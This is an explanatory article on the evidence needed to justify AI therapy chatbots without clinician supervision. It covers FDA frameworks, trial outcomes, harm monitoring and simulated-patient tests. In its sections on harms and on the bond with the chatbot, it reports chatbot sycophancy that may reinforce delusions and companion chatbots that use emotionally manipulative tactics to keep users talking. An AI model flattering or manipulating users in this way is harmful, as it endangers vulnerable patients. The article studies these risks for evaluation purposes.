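# What evidence would justify AI therapy without clinician supervision

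## What AI therapy is and how much supervision it can have

AI therapy is the treatment of a mental health condition through conversation with an AI system. The system is usually a text chatbot or voice agent that runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Most of the research concerns depression and anxiety in adults. In some versions a clinician reads the conversations. Versions in which nobody reads them need much more supporting evidence.

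On 6 November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, presented a hypothetical case to a panel of outside advisers. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a patient with major depression who has become occasionally tearful as life stresses increase. The patient has refused every recommendation of therapy but is willing to try software, so a clinician prescribes a chatbot that imitates conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The hypothetical product is intended for adults aged 22 and over who have major depression and are not in therapy.

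The agency then asked what would change if the manufacturer wanted a wider market. The manufacturer could sell the device over the counter to people who already have a diagnosis. It could have the device diagnose and treat people with no health professional involved. Or it could extend that version to several conditions related to sadness, for people who feel sad and have never seen a clinician about it. The advisers were more comfortable with mild symptoms than with moderate or severe depression, even though the chatbot's replies could be identical in every case.

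### From advice to treatment

In decision support, the most cautious arrangement, the AI advises a clinician, who decides what care the patient receives. Limbic, which makes AI tools for mental health care, supplies US providers with intake and triage software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Such software collects a new patient's symptoms and suggests how urgent the case is.

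In supervised use, the AI talks to the patient while a clinician reviews the conversations and can step in. Limbic's newer product, Unpacked, works this way. Its voice agent uses an ordinary phone line to deliver 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The patients have clinically significant depression or anxiety and are on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65. Clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time, and can adjust the treatment or take it over.

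In unsupervised use, the AI treats the patient and no clinician reviews the conversations. The FDA's hypothetical device that diagnoses and treats patients without a health professional is a clear example. By this definition, the prescription version is also unsupervised once the patient is at home. A clinician decides who starts treatment, but nobody reviews the sessions, so the prescription has very little effect on what happens weeks later.

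Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024) had already drawn a similar scale, borrowed from self-driving cars, in *Large Language Models Could Change the Future of Behavioral Healthcare*. In their "assistive" stage, the AI does small, limited tasks, such as summarising a patient's worksheet. In the "collaborative" stage, it drafts much of the therapy, and a therapist checks and adapts each draft before the patient sees it. In the "fully autonomous" stage, it would assess the patient, choose an intervention and deliver a whole course of treatment with no direct oversight. Unpacked falls somewhere between collaborative and autonomous. Its clinicians do not approve each sentence before the patient hears it, so a bad reply can reach the patient before a human knows about it.

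The FDA's own scale came in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, which the agency presents in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as a basis for discussion and neither guidance nor policy. It grades what a piece of software does at four levels, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists:

- non-directive, where the software gives information, such as a risk score for a future heart problem;
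- action-directing, where it tells someone what to do, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care;
- action-taking under the supervision of a health professional;
- fully autonomous.

The two examples come from Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Unpacked is an example of the third level, according to *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026), a regulatory consultant's study of the product.

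A second axis is the severity of the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Giese rates Unpacked as limited, largely because it excludes anyone with suicidal thoughts, a psychotic disorder, dementia or an eating disorder, and people over 80 with signs of frailty. Giese thinks it might be rated moderate without those exclusions. These ratings are the opinion of one consultant, whose firm sells advice to makers of such devices, and the FDA has not published its own.

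Conversation makes a chatbot hard to place on the first axis. The FDA acknowledges that the boundary between "non-directive" and "action-directing" may be blurry, and Arnold & Porter note that a chat that starts with general information can grow more directive as it goes on. A chatbot may begin by explaining what depression is and, forty messages later, be advising someone whether to leave a marriage. The product's label cannot settle which level applies. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each region of the grid would require.

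### What changes when the clinician leaves

A supervising clinician does several jobs. Without the clinician, each of those jobs passes to someone or something else.

| Arrangement | Who judges whether the patient is suitable | Who notices an error | Who acts in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Clinician | Clinician, before the patient receives anything | Clinician |
| Supervised use (Unpacked) | Limbic's clinical service, with a list of exclusions | Software checks, then a clinician who reviews sessions | Clinician, after an automatic alert |
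| The FDA's prescription chatbot, at home | Prescriber, at the start | Patient or software | Patient, with a plan agreed beforehand |
| The FDA's over-the-counter version that diagnoses | Software | Patient or software | Patient or software |

A good safety record from supervised use cannot simply carry over to unsupervised use, because it reflects the clinicians' corrections as well as the software. Suppose a system gives a harmful reply in 2 of every 1,000 conversations, and a reviewing clinician catches three quarters of those in time to correct them. The rate of uncorrected harmful replies is then 0.5 per 1,000, but the same software without the reviewer has a rate of 2 per 1,000. These numbers are invented, but Lenz sees the same relationship in the FDA's framework, where less oversight means a higher probability that a wrong output does harm.

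Patients are a weak substitute for a clinician in checking the AI's replies. The FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to tell when an output is unreliable. Depression can make this harder, since a bleak reply may sound sensible to someone who already feels hopeless.

Suitability is hard to judge because other problems can produce the symptoms of depression. The FDA's advisers wanted a clinician to evaluate each person fully before any prescription, partly to find causes such as substance use or a metabolic condition. An over-the-counter chatbot would have to rely on what the person chooses to type. It would also have to identify the people Unpacked excludes, some of whom will not say that they belong to an excluded group.

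Unpacked screens each message and sends patients who seem at risk to a human. Giese reports that one component, the model that looks for suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others, scored an F1 of 0.69 on its own in a test of 2,626 messages. F1 combines the share of real cases a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and a perfect detector scores 1. A score of 0.69 looks reasonable for one layer among several with a clinician behind it, but would be worrying for the only safeguard. False alarms also do harm if they send frightened people to emergency services they do not need.

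The FDA's hypothetical patient, who has refused therapy, illustrates a serious argument for allowing unsupervised use. If the product requires a clinician's supervision and the patient won't accept a clinician, the patient will probably go untreated. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) reports that 57.8 million US adults have a mental illness and that many of them often don't get consistent care. Supervision is also a matter of degree. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the AI lets the company support many more patients than its supply of clinicians would otherwise allow. The more patients each clinician has, the less of each conversation the clinician can read, and at some ratio supervised use differs from unsupervised use mostly in name. Whether an unsupervised product is good enough therefore depends on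 what it replaces and on how much clinicians actually checked the supervised version.

### How a trial measures a treatment

Depression often improves by itself, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst, so improvement in a group of chatbot users after two months is weak evidence that the chatbot helped. A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference larger than luck would produce comes from the treatment.

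A trial measures a treatment's effect against a comparison group, so the result depends on what that group receives. People in a waitlist control receive the treatment only after the study ends. Such a trial can show whether the chatbot works better than waiting, but it can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of receiving attention and expecting to get better. People who know that help is coming may also put off looking for it elsewhere, which would make the treatment look more effective. The FDA's advisers doubted that waitlists were the right comparison for these products. An active control gives the comparison group another treatment, or a sham program that matches the real one in time and appearance but lacks the ingredient being tested.

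Trials of digital treatments for depression often measure severity with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with nine items, each asking how often a symptom has troubled the person over the past two weeks. Answers are scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27, and higher is worse. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, who published it in 2001, set 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. The ninth item asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. In a clinic somebody sees that answer, but an unsupervised product that uses the questionnaire needs a rule for responding to any answer above 0.

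Trials often report their result as an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. In a hypothetical trial of the FDA's chatbot, both groups start with an average PHQ-9 of 15. After eight weeks the chatbot group averages 9 and the waitlist group 12, with a standard deviation of 6. The effect size is (12 − 9) / 6 = 0.5, which is medium by a common rule of thumb. If the trial also had an active control group that ended at 10, the effect size against that group would be (10 − 9) / 6, or about 0.17, even though the chatbot patients' scores were the same. Anyone comparing two AI therapy products by their effect sizes therefore has to look at the control groups first. The spread of scores also matters, because if the patients had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 4, the same 3-point difference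 from the waitlist group would have given an effect size of 0.75.

The eight-week score measures how people are doing when treatment stops. Researchers measure them again at follow-up, perhaps six months or a year later, to learn whether the gain lasted or the symptoms came back. The FDA described its hypothetical device as giving therapy in an ongoing manner, so there may be no last session unless the trial's designers impose one. A follow-up measurement may then include some people who stopped long ago and others who are still using the chatbot.

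### What the FDA has authorised so far

No generative AI product (one that composes its own text, speech or images) has FDA authorisation for a mental health condition. The evidence for this is good, though it comes from separate sources. Before the November 2025 meeting, the FDA stated that it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health, and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. The agency updated its public list on 4 September 2026, according to FDA's *CDRH New*. Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on that version and found no generative AI product for mental health among them. The app company Veisund publishes Moen's tracker, *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*

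After the August discussion paper, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices would not be enough to establish this, because the *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page warned in an earlier version that the list was not comprehensive, and it did not yet tag devices that contain language models.

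That broader statement is open to dispute. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that UpDoc, an insulin management tool whose maker says it uses language models that talk to patients, was cleared on 23 December 2025. The disagreement is probably about how much the language model does in the cleared device; Giese describes its role as limited. UpDoc treats diabetes, and the closest recent psychiatric clearance is for Motivista, which Moen dates to 30 July 2026. Motivista is a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia, used alongside a clinician's care, and it is not conversational AI.

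Unpacked is on the US market by another route, an FDA pilot called TEMPO. Under the pilot, the FDA agrees not to enforce certain requirements, which can include authorisation before sale, while a manufacturer collects data on real patients. The FDA expects participants to apply for authorisation eventually. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page, eligible conditions include depression and anxiety, but devices must be for use with clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, so a fully autonomous therapist could not enter. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency was still planning its wider policy and had received hundreds of public comments.

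People also use general chatbots for the same purpose. At the November 2025 meeting, William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, described a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently oversee these commercial chatbots. Consumer wellness apps stay outside its oversight by limiting their claims. Moen notes that an app offering help with stress can qualify under the FDA's wellness policy, but one that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder cannot.

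## Which outcomes show lasting benefit or harm

To claim that a chatbot treats depression, a company needs evidence that patients got better and stayed better, and some idea of how many people the chatbot harmed. The average PHQ-9 score at the end of an eight-week trial is a rough measure of improvement and gives almost no information about relapse or harm. It is a rough measure because an average of 9 could mean that everyone improved somewhat, or that half the patients recovered while the other half stayed ill.

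### Turning scores into outcomes

Researchers therefore also sort individual patients into categories, using cut-offs on the PHQ-9.

| Outcome | Usual rule on the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|
| Response | The score falls by at least half and ends below 10 |
| Remission | The score is below 5 |
| Reliable recovery | The score starts at 10 or more, falls by at least 6 points and ends at 9 or below |
| Relapse | After recovery, the score rises by at least 6 points and reaches 10 or more |
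| Sustained recovery | No relapse at any follow-up during a stated period |
| Deterioration | The score rises by at least 6 points |

The rules for response and remission appear in *Real-World Effectiveness and Safety of Esketamine Nasal Spray in Treatment-Resistant Depression*, a study of an antidepressant drug. Some researchers require only the halving for a response. England's National Health Service (NHS) uses the 6-point rule in its talking therapy program. Palacios, Enrique and colleagues (2022) applied that rule to people who had finished an online CBT course with regular support from a trained practitioner, in *Durability of treatment effects following internet‐delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for depression*.

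Suppose a patient scores 16 before treatment, 7 after eight weeks and 15 at twelve months. The first drop of 9 points, or 56%, takes the score below 10, so the patient has responded and meets the rule for reliable recovery, but 7 is not low enough for remission. The later 8-point rise, back above 10, is a relapse. This patient would count as a success in a trial that stopped at eight weeks. Comparing only the first and last scores would show a 1-point improvement and miss both the recovery and the relapse.

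Whether a patient has relapsed depends on how remission is defined. *Evolving Definitions of Mental Illness and Wellness* defines relapse as a return of symptoms after remission, and remission as the virtual disappearance of symptoms. Under that definition, a patient whose symptoms eased but never virtually disappeared has not relapsed if they get worse again. *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse*, the plan for a study in primary care, counts any score below 10 as remission, so the same patient could have relapsed if their score had fallen below 10. A company could lower its relapse count by choosing the stricter definition of remission, so a trial's designers should fix the definition before they see any data.

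The meaning of "sustained recovery" varies even more. It usually means lasting remission, but researchers differ on how long remission must last, so a claim of sustained recovery means little unless the period is given. In *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*, the phrase covers people who were already below the cut-off when treatment began and stayed there, which is much easier to achieve.

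The rate of lasting recovery that Palacios and colleagues report depends heavily on who is counted. Of the 241 people assigned to the online course, 89 met the recovery rule, which in that study also required a low anxiety score. Over the next nine months, 26 of the 89 relapsed. The 63 who stayed well were 71% of those who had recovered but only 26% of everyone offered the treatment. The 26% figure is somewhat strict, since it counts people with no final score as failures and leaves out those who improved later. The whole group's average PHQ-9 score fell from 8.2 to 6.8 over the same nine months, so the average alone would not have shown the relapses.

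Ten of the 26 relapses involved anxiety alone, and a trial that used only the PHQ-9 would have missed them. The PHQ-9 also covers only the previous two weeks, so three follow-ups in nine months cover about six weeks out of 39. Someone who became ill and recovered between two follow-ups would be recorded as having stayed well.

### Separating real change from measurement error

People's answers to a depression questionnaire can vary even when their depression hasn't changed. The psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax developed the reliable change index to account for this. *The circle of security parenting and parental conflict* describes the index as the change in a person's score divided by the standard error of the difference between two scores. If the result is 1.96 or more, measurement error alone would be unlikely to produce a change that large.

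The smallest reliable change is therefore:

1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − r)

Here SD is the standard deviation of scores in the group, and r is the questionnaire's reliability, which runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no error). With an SD of 6 and a reliability of 0.84, the calculation goes like this:

- The error in one score is 6 × √0.16 = 2.4 points.
- Both scores contain error, so the error in the difference is 2.4 × √2, or about 3.4 points.
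- Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 6.7 points.

PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so a patient in this group must change by at least 7 points. The NHS rule of 6 is also reasonable, because the threshold depends on the group. Scores in the online CBT study had a standard deviation of 4.9 before treatment, which with the same reliability gives a threshold of 5.4 points, or 6 in practice. Reliability also varies. *Effectiveness of the Program to Encourage Active, Rewarding Lives (PEARLS)* reports a reliability of only 0.628, based on how consistently people answered the nine items. With an SD of 6, that would raise the threshold above 10 points. Two trials could therefore report different deterioration rates for very similar patients, so readers need to know which threshold each trial used.

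The index also produces false alarms. At the 1.96 cut-off, about 2.5% of people whose depression has not changed will seem to have deteriorated, and another 2.5% will seem to have improved. The natural ups and downs of depression add to the number who seem to have deteriorated, so a 3% deterioration rate among chatbot users is hard to interpret without the rate in a comparison group.

Strict thresholds can also miss harm. The esketamine study uses 5 points as the smallest drop that matters to patients. If a 5-point rise matters as much, the 6-point rule will miss some people whom the treatment has made noticeably worse. A trial should therefore report the full distribution of score changes as well as the number of people past the threshold. It should also count those who left without a final score, because patients who get worse and quit may be among them. In the online CBT study, 55 of the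 241 people had no score at the end of treatment.

### What a depression score leaves out

A person can sleep better and feel less hopeless but still be unable to work, or return to work and see friends while some symptoms remain. *Evolving Definitions of Mental Illness and Wellness* cites studies in which even minor depression often came with disability, so a depression score below 10 does not guarantee that someone is functioning normally. Researchers can measure daily functioning directly with tools such as the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which has five questions, each scored from 0 to 8, on how much a problem interferes with work, home life, leisure and relationships.

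Few chatbot studies have done much to measure outcomes that show lasting benefit or harm. *Evaluating Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Jabir, Martinengo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 32 studies that used 203 measuring instruments in total, of which 57 measured psychiatric symptoms and only four measured social functioning. The FDA's advisers asked for functional outcomes in addition to the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

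Interviews and questionnaires can also give different results. In the online CBT study, 88 patients who had recovered according to questionnaires also had data from a structured diagnostic interview, the MINI. By that interview, 22 of them still had a diagnosis of depression or an anxiety disorder when treatment ended. Relapse rates were similar for patients with a diagnosis (7 of 22, or 32%) and without one (19 of 66, or 29%), but the numbers are too small to show whether the interview predicts relapse.

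Interviews can also reduce bias in chatbot trials. Patients know whether they have been using a chatbot or are on a waiting list for one, and those who enjoyed it may give it generous scores. An interviewer who doesn't know the patient's group is less prone to this bias, but still relies on the patient's answers and may learn the group if the patient mentions the chatbot. Researchers can check whether interviewers could tell by asking them to guess each patient's group.

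Long follow-up also complicates the results because people find other help. Palacios and colleagues mention an earlier study of online CBT in which 55% of participants received additional treatment during follow-up. If a chatbot user starts an antidepressant in month three and is well in month twelve, the chatbot may have contributed nothing, or it may have helped by persuading the user to see a doctor. A trial needs to record the date and type of any other care in both groups, along with the patients' scores. If many more people in the comparison group found other treatment, the two groups could end up with equal scores even though the chatbot worked.

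None of the PHQ-9's nine items covers how often a person sees other people, so social contact is easy to overlook. At the FDA's meeting, the military psychiatrist Anthony Becker described patients whose relationships with AI tools had undermined their plans to see more people. Such a patient might feel less lonely at first but be more isolated a year later. Trials could measure both loneliness and time spent with other people at each follow-up.

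### How to look for harm

An adverse event is something bad that happens to a participant during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. It is hard to tell what caused an event in any one participant, so researchers record all of them and compare how often they occur in each group. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (Munir, Dallison and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 1 in 10 participants in randomised trials have an adverse event. If a trial with a hundred participants reports none, the researchers probably didn't look for them.

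Many studies don't check for harm. Munir and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of self-guided digital tools for young people, and only 12 described how the researchers assessed adverse events. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. None defined an adverse event, and only two described a formal process for monitoring them. In ordinary therapy trials, therapists can notice when something is wrong. For example, in the trial planned in *A flexible module-based cognitive behavioral therapy for gaming disorder*, therapists meet each participant weekly, and participants also fill in a questionnaire on negative effects. A trial without therapists has to ask participants about harm at fixed times and follow up with those who don't answer.

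**Suicidal behaviour.** The ninth PHQ-9 item covers only thoughts, so it cannot show whether someone attempted suicide. Trials need structured interviews, hospital records and death records to find attempts, including among participants who stopped using the chatbot. Five of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so an absence of suicidal behaviour in those studies is weak evidence that a product anyone can download is safe.

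A false negative occurs when someone is in danger and the software fails to detect it. The FDA's advisers wanted false-negative rates for safety events as an outcome. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a list of measures from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), gives figures for a crisis filter made by the health technology company Verily. In an external evaluation, the filter caught 98.2% of real crises (its sensitivity) and correctly left alone 85.9% of harmless messages (its specificity).

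Because crises are rare, a filter with those figures would still raise mostly false alarms, and the cases it missed would be hard to find. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 100,000 messages come from people in crisis. The filter would catch 491 and miss 9. It would also flag about 14,000 harmless messages, so only about one alarm in thirty would be real. The 9 missed messages would be among roughly 85,000 that the filter had passed as safe. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these at random would most likely find none, and would have to read nearly 10,000 to expect to find one. In unsupervised use nobody reads them, so the company would not know the filter's false-negative rate.

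A therapy AI also needs to respond well after it notices a crisis. VERA-MH, a suicide-safety test in CHAI's list, has separate scores for detecting possible risk, asking follow-up questions to confirm it, and guiding the person to human help. Most models score high on detection and markedly lower on the other two. A trial should therefore record what happened after each alarm, including whether the person reached anyone.

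**Reinforced delusions.** A chatbot that agrees too readily may strengthen a false belief over weeks, even if each reply looks harmless. Someone with a growing delusion of special importance may feel energetic and score well on a depression questionnaire. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) call for assessing chatbot safety by trajectories rather than end points. In practice, that would mean clinicians reading some users' conversations from the whole period in order and asking about psychotic symptoms in interviews. Interviewing a relative would also help, because a person with a delusion may not think anything is wrong.

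**Dependence.** Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, write that dependence on chatbots looks very different from dependence on traditional digital health devices. Researchers have not agreed on how to define dependence on chatbots. Hours of use are a poor test, since a long conversation may be part of the treatment. Better signs would be failed attempts to cut down, distress when the service is unavailable, or giving up other people or activities for it. Researchers could also track patients' scores after access ends.

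**Delay in seeking human care** may not show up in the chatbot's own records, because the harm is a doctor's appointment that never took place. *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention*, a plan for a trial of an AI education tool for surgical patients, counts delayed medical consultation as a possible adverse event. A depression trial could do the same by recording the number of days until clinician contact for each patient who deteriorates or reports suicidal thoughts, then comparing the chatbot group with the control group. Overall use of other care would not reveal the delay, since a chatbot might reduce both unnecessary and urgent appointments.

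### How much safety a record of no events can show

Reports on new treatments often state that no serious harm occurred. How reassuring that is depends on how many people received the treatment. If a harm affects a proportion p of patients, the chance that none of n patients experiences it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the harm's rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, that value is very close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

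In the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, 106 people received the chatbot. If none of them had suffered a particular harm, the upper bound on its rate would be 3/106, or about 2.8%. That would not rule out a harm that affects 2% of patients, because there would still be a 12% chance of seeing no cases among 106 people. For a harm that affects 1 person in 1,000, that chance would be 90%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people with no cases, and a single case among them would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 per 1,000.

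The length of follow-up matters as well as the number of participants. Following 106 people for eight weeks each gives about 16 person-years of observation. If no events occur, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 18 events per 100 people per year. That is a very weak guarantee for a product people may use for years, and it holds later only if the risk in month ten is the same as in month one. Dependence and reinforced delusions probably take time to develop, so their risk may well be higher later.

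The bound weakens further if researchers lose touch with participants. Average attrition was about 19% among the studies lasting under eight weeks that Jabir and colleagues reviewed. If researchers lost touch with that share of the 106, they would know the outcomes of only 86 people, and the upper bound would rise to 3.5%. The calculation also assumes that the researchers would have noticed each event and that the trial's patients resemble the people who will use the product.

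### The bond with the chatbot and time in the app

Chatbot developers often report that users feel close to the product or spend many hours with it. The therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between therapist and patient, which includes agreement on goals and tasks as well as the personal bond. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that Therabot's users rated their alliance with it at about 3.6 on average on a standard 1-to-5 questionnaire, and describes this as moderate. Most of the other studies in that review didn't measure alliance directly.

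In human therapy, patients who report a stronger alliance with their therapist tend to do better, and a patient who dislikes a chatbot will probably stop using it. But the link between alliance and improvement does not prove that the bond causes the improvement, because people who are already getting better may also feel warmer towards whatever is helping them. Measuring the bond in the second week, before most of the improvement, would reduce this problem but not remove it. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a warmer or a more neutral version of the same chatbot and compare their later symptoms.

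Chatbots can also win affection through flattery, which has little to do with treatment. Stanford HAI (2025), a research institute, and scholars from two other universities warned the FDA in a comment about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users and praise them. A good therapist sometimes has to challenge a patient, and CBT depends on it. A chatbot that never challenged patients might well score higher on measures of the bond than one that did. At the FDA's meeting, Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot work, agreed that a bond is to be expected but wanted products to direct it toward treatment rather than companionship.

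Time in the app is even harder to interpret. Ten hours a week could mean that a patient is practising new skills every day, or that the patient can't sleep and has nobody else to talk to. A fall in use could mean that the patient has given up or has recovered. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't help much, because the two groups differed before they started. Heavy users may have been more motivated or had more severe symptoms.

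Usage data can help explain why a trial found no benefit, because they show whether patients received enough of the treatment for it to have had an effect. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, told the FDA's advisers that insurers worry that most digital tools have very low sustained use and that generative AI may promote engagement without clinical value. A company that earns more when people keep using its product also has an incentive to promote engagement whether or not it helps them. Stanford HAI's comment cites evidence that some companion chatbots use emotionally manipulative tactics to keep users talking, so high usage could itself be harmful to patients.

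### The lack of an agreed set of outcomes

In many fields of medicine, researchers agree on a core outcome set, a short list of outcomes that every trial should report, so that readers can compare and combine results. AI therapy has none. Of the 203 instruments that Jabir and colleagues counted, 150 appeared in only one study, and for 107, the researchers who used them cited no evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Jabir and colleagues called for a minimum core set in 2023. Three years later, Olisaeloka and colleagues still found no study that used a validated instrument for the harms particular to generative AI, such as invented facts or failed responses to a crisis.

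CHAI's list is the most detailed attempt to fill the gap, though developers can choose which of its measures to use. It includes response and remission rates, effect sizes and crisis tests, and CHAI warns against using an effect size alone. The list is aimed at wellness apps, and many of its measures grade the model's replies instead of tracking patients. CHAI compiled it from published research and its members' suggestions, and acknowledges in its *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* that long-term outcome data are limited. CHAI gives no universal pass mark for most of the measures of model behaviour.

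The closest thing to a consensus on outcomes comes from youth services. *Consensus derived client outcomes and clinician actions for youth online chat* surveyed young people, clinicians and academics separately about which outcomes matter in online chat support. But clinicians staff those chats, so the resulting list was never meant to cover the risks that users become dependent on a chatbot or that it misses warning signs. The method would suit AI therapy well, particularly because it gives patients their own panel. Patients may care more about getting back to work, or no longer needing the chatbot, than about a few points on the PHQ-9.

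## Tests with simulated patients and expert ratings

Developers can test a therapy chatbot by having it talk to a simulated patient, which is a language model instructed to play someone with, say, depression. They can run hundreds of these conversations in a few days, at low cost and without putting anyone at risk, and then have clinicians or another model score the transcripts. These tests give detailed information about how a chatbot behaves, but they don't measure whether real people recover or relapse. Their value as evidence for unsupervised use therefore depends on how well the scores predict patient outcomes.

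### How a test runs

Most tests have the same four steps:

1. Researchers write a patient profile with a history, symptoms and a way of talking.
2. A language model receives the profile and plays that patient.
3. The system under test replies as the therapist, and the two continue for a set number of messages.
4. A judge model or a human expert scores the transcript against a written rubric.

Researchers can build the profiles from survey statistics or from individual people's data. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, combined five types of drinker from a survey of 1,484 people with alcohol dependence with three levels of readiness to change. This gave fifteen profiles, and they simulated the more common types more often. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, used the chat histories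 of 22 people who had donated at least six months of conversations with general-purpose chatbots. A model condensed each history into topics and facts, and the researchers then varied each person's tone and knowledge of health to make 1,584 profiles.

Language models have difficulty playing patients realistically because they tend to be agreeable. A model that has the whole profile in its instructions may reveal its most painful memories within a few messages, accept the therapist's first suggestion and resolve its problem by the end of the session. Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PATIENTACT* that such compliant patients inflate the scores of AI therapists. In their simulator, PatientAct, the patient reveals a memory only when trust reaches the threshold set for that memory. Trust runs from 1 to 4, starts at 2.5, and changes by 0.25 or 0.5 after an exchange, depending on the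 therapist's behavior. If the therapist asks about a childhood rejection too early, the simulated patient goes quiet, changes the subject or pushes back.

Steenstra and colleagues simulated patients whose psychological states change during the conversation. Before each reply, their model interprets the therapist's message based on the patient's beliefs, then updates ten states, such as hopelessness and craving, on a scale from 1 to 5. It also records the reasons for the changes and selects a way of coping. For example, a patient who believes that nothing can help might hear advice to stop drinking completely as an impossible demand, which would raise the hopelessness score from 4 to 5.

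The length of the simulated conversations varies widely. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) used ten messages, five from each side, and compares this to 10 or 15 minutes of online therapy. *The Thinking Therapist* (Tahir, 2025) used single sessions of 25 turns to test acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which tries to change how people relate to difficult thoughts instead of removing them. Steenstra and colleagues simulated up to four weekly sessions, and Min and colleagues simulated 60.

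Researchers often score AI therapists with a scale that supervisors use for human therapists. Huang and colleagues used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which grades eleven CBT skills from 0 to 6, and added four yes-or-no safety items, such as whether the therapist failed to address a crisis. Two clinicians trained in CBT scored a set of transcripts, and the researchers compared those scores with a judge model's.

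| Study | What it tested | Who played the patient | Amount of conversation | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steenstra and colleagues | Chatbots as counsellors for alcohol problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 369 sessions, up to four per patient | Models |
| Huang and colleagues | A CBT judge model, then a chatbot trained with it | o3-mini, and Gemma 3 during training | 116 short conversations for checking the judge | Two clinicians and models |
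| Sabour and colleagues | Four patient simulators, for depression and anxiety | GPT-4o | 160 single sessions | Raters with a psychology background, and a model |
| Min and colleagues | An everyday assistant with a memory | Qwen 3-8B | 14,256 runs of 60 sessions | Models, with people checking samples |
| Tahir | Six versions of a small model giving ACT | GPT-5 mini | 900 single sessions | A model trained on human ratings |

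### What the tests have found

Steenstra and colleagues compared five chatbots and a US government booklet about drinking, which simulated patients read in place of a conversation. The chatbots were ChatGPT with almost no instructions, the popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI, a deliberately cruel chatbot, and ChatGPT and Gemini with detailed instructions for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. Each of the six had 30 simulated patients. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because patients left treatment or died by suicide in the simulation.

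The cruel chatbot was included as a check on the method, and all of its patients left after one session. It also had fewer recorded self-harm crises than the other chatbots, probably because its patients left before they could express one.

The results for the other five were as follows.

| "Therapist" | Adverse events | Severe psychological crises | Simulated suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, minimal instructions | 217 | 7 | 3 |
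| Gemini, motivational interviewing | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, motivational interviewing | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

Detailed therapy instructions made ChatGPT check for danger more often, but its simulated patients had many more adverse events than those treated by ChatGPT without the instructions. Gemini did much better with the same instructions. A developer would not have predicted either result from reading them. Newer models have since replaced these 2025 versions, so the ranking doesn't show how current products compare.

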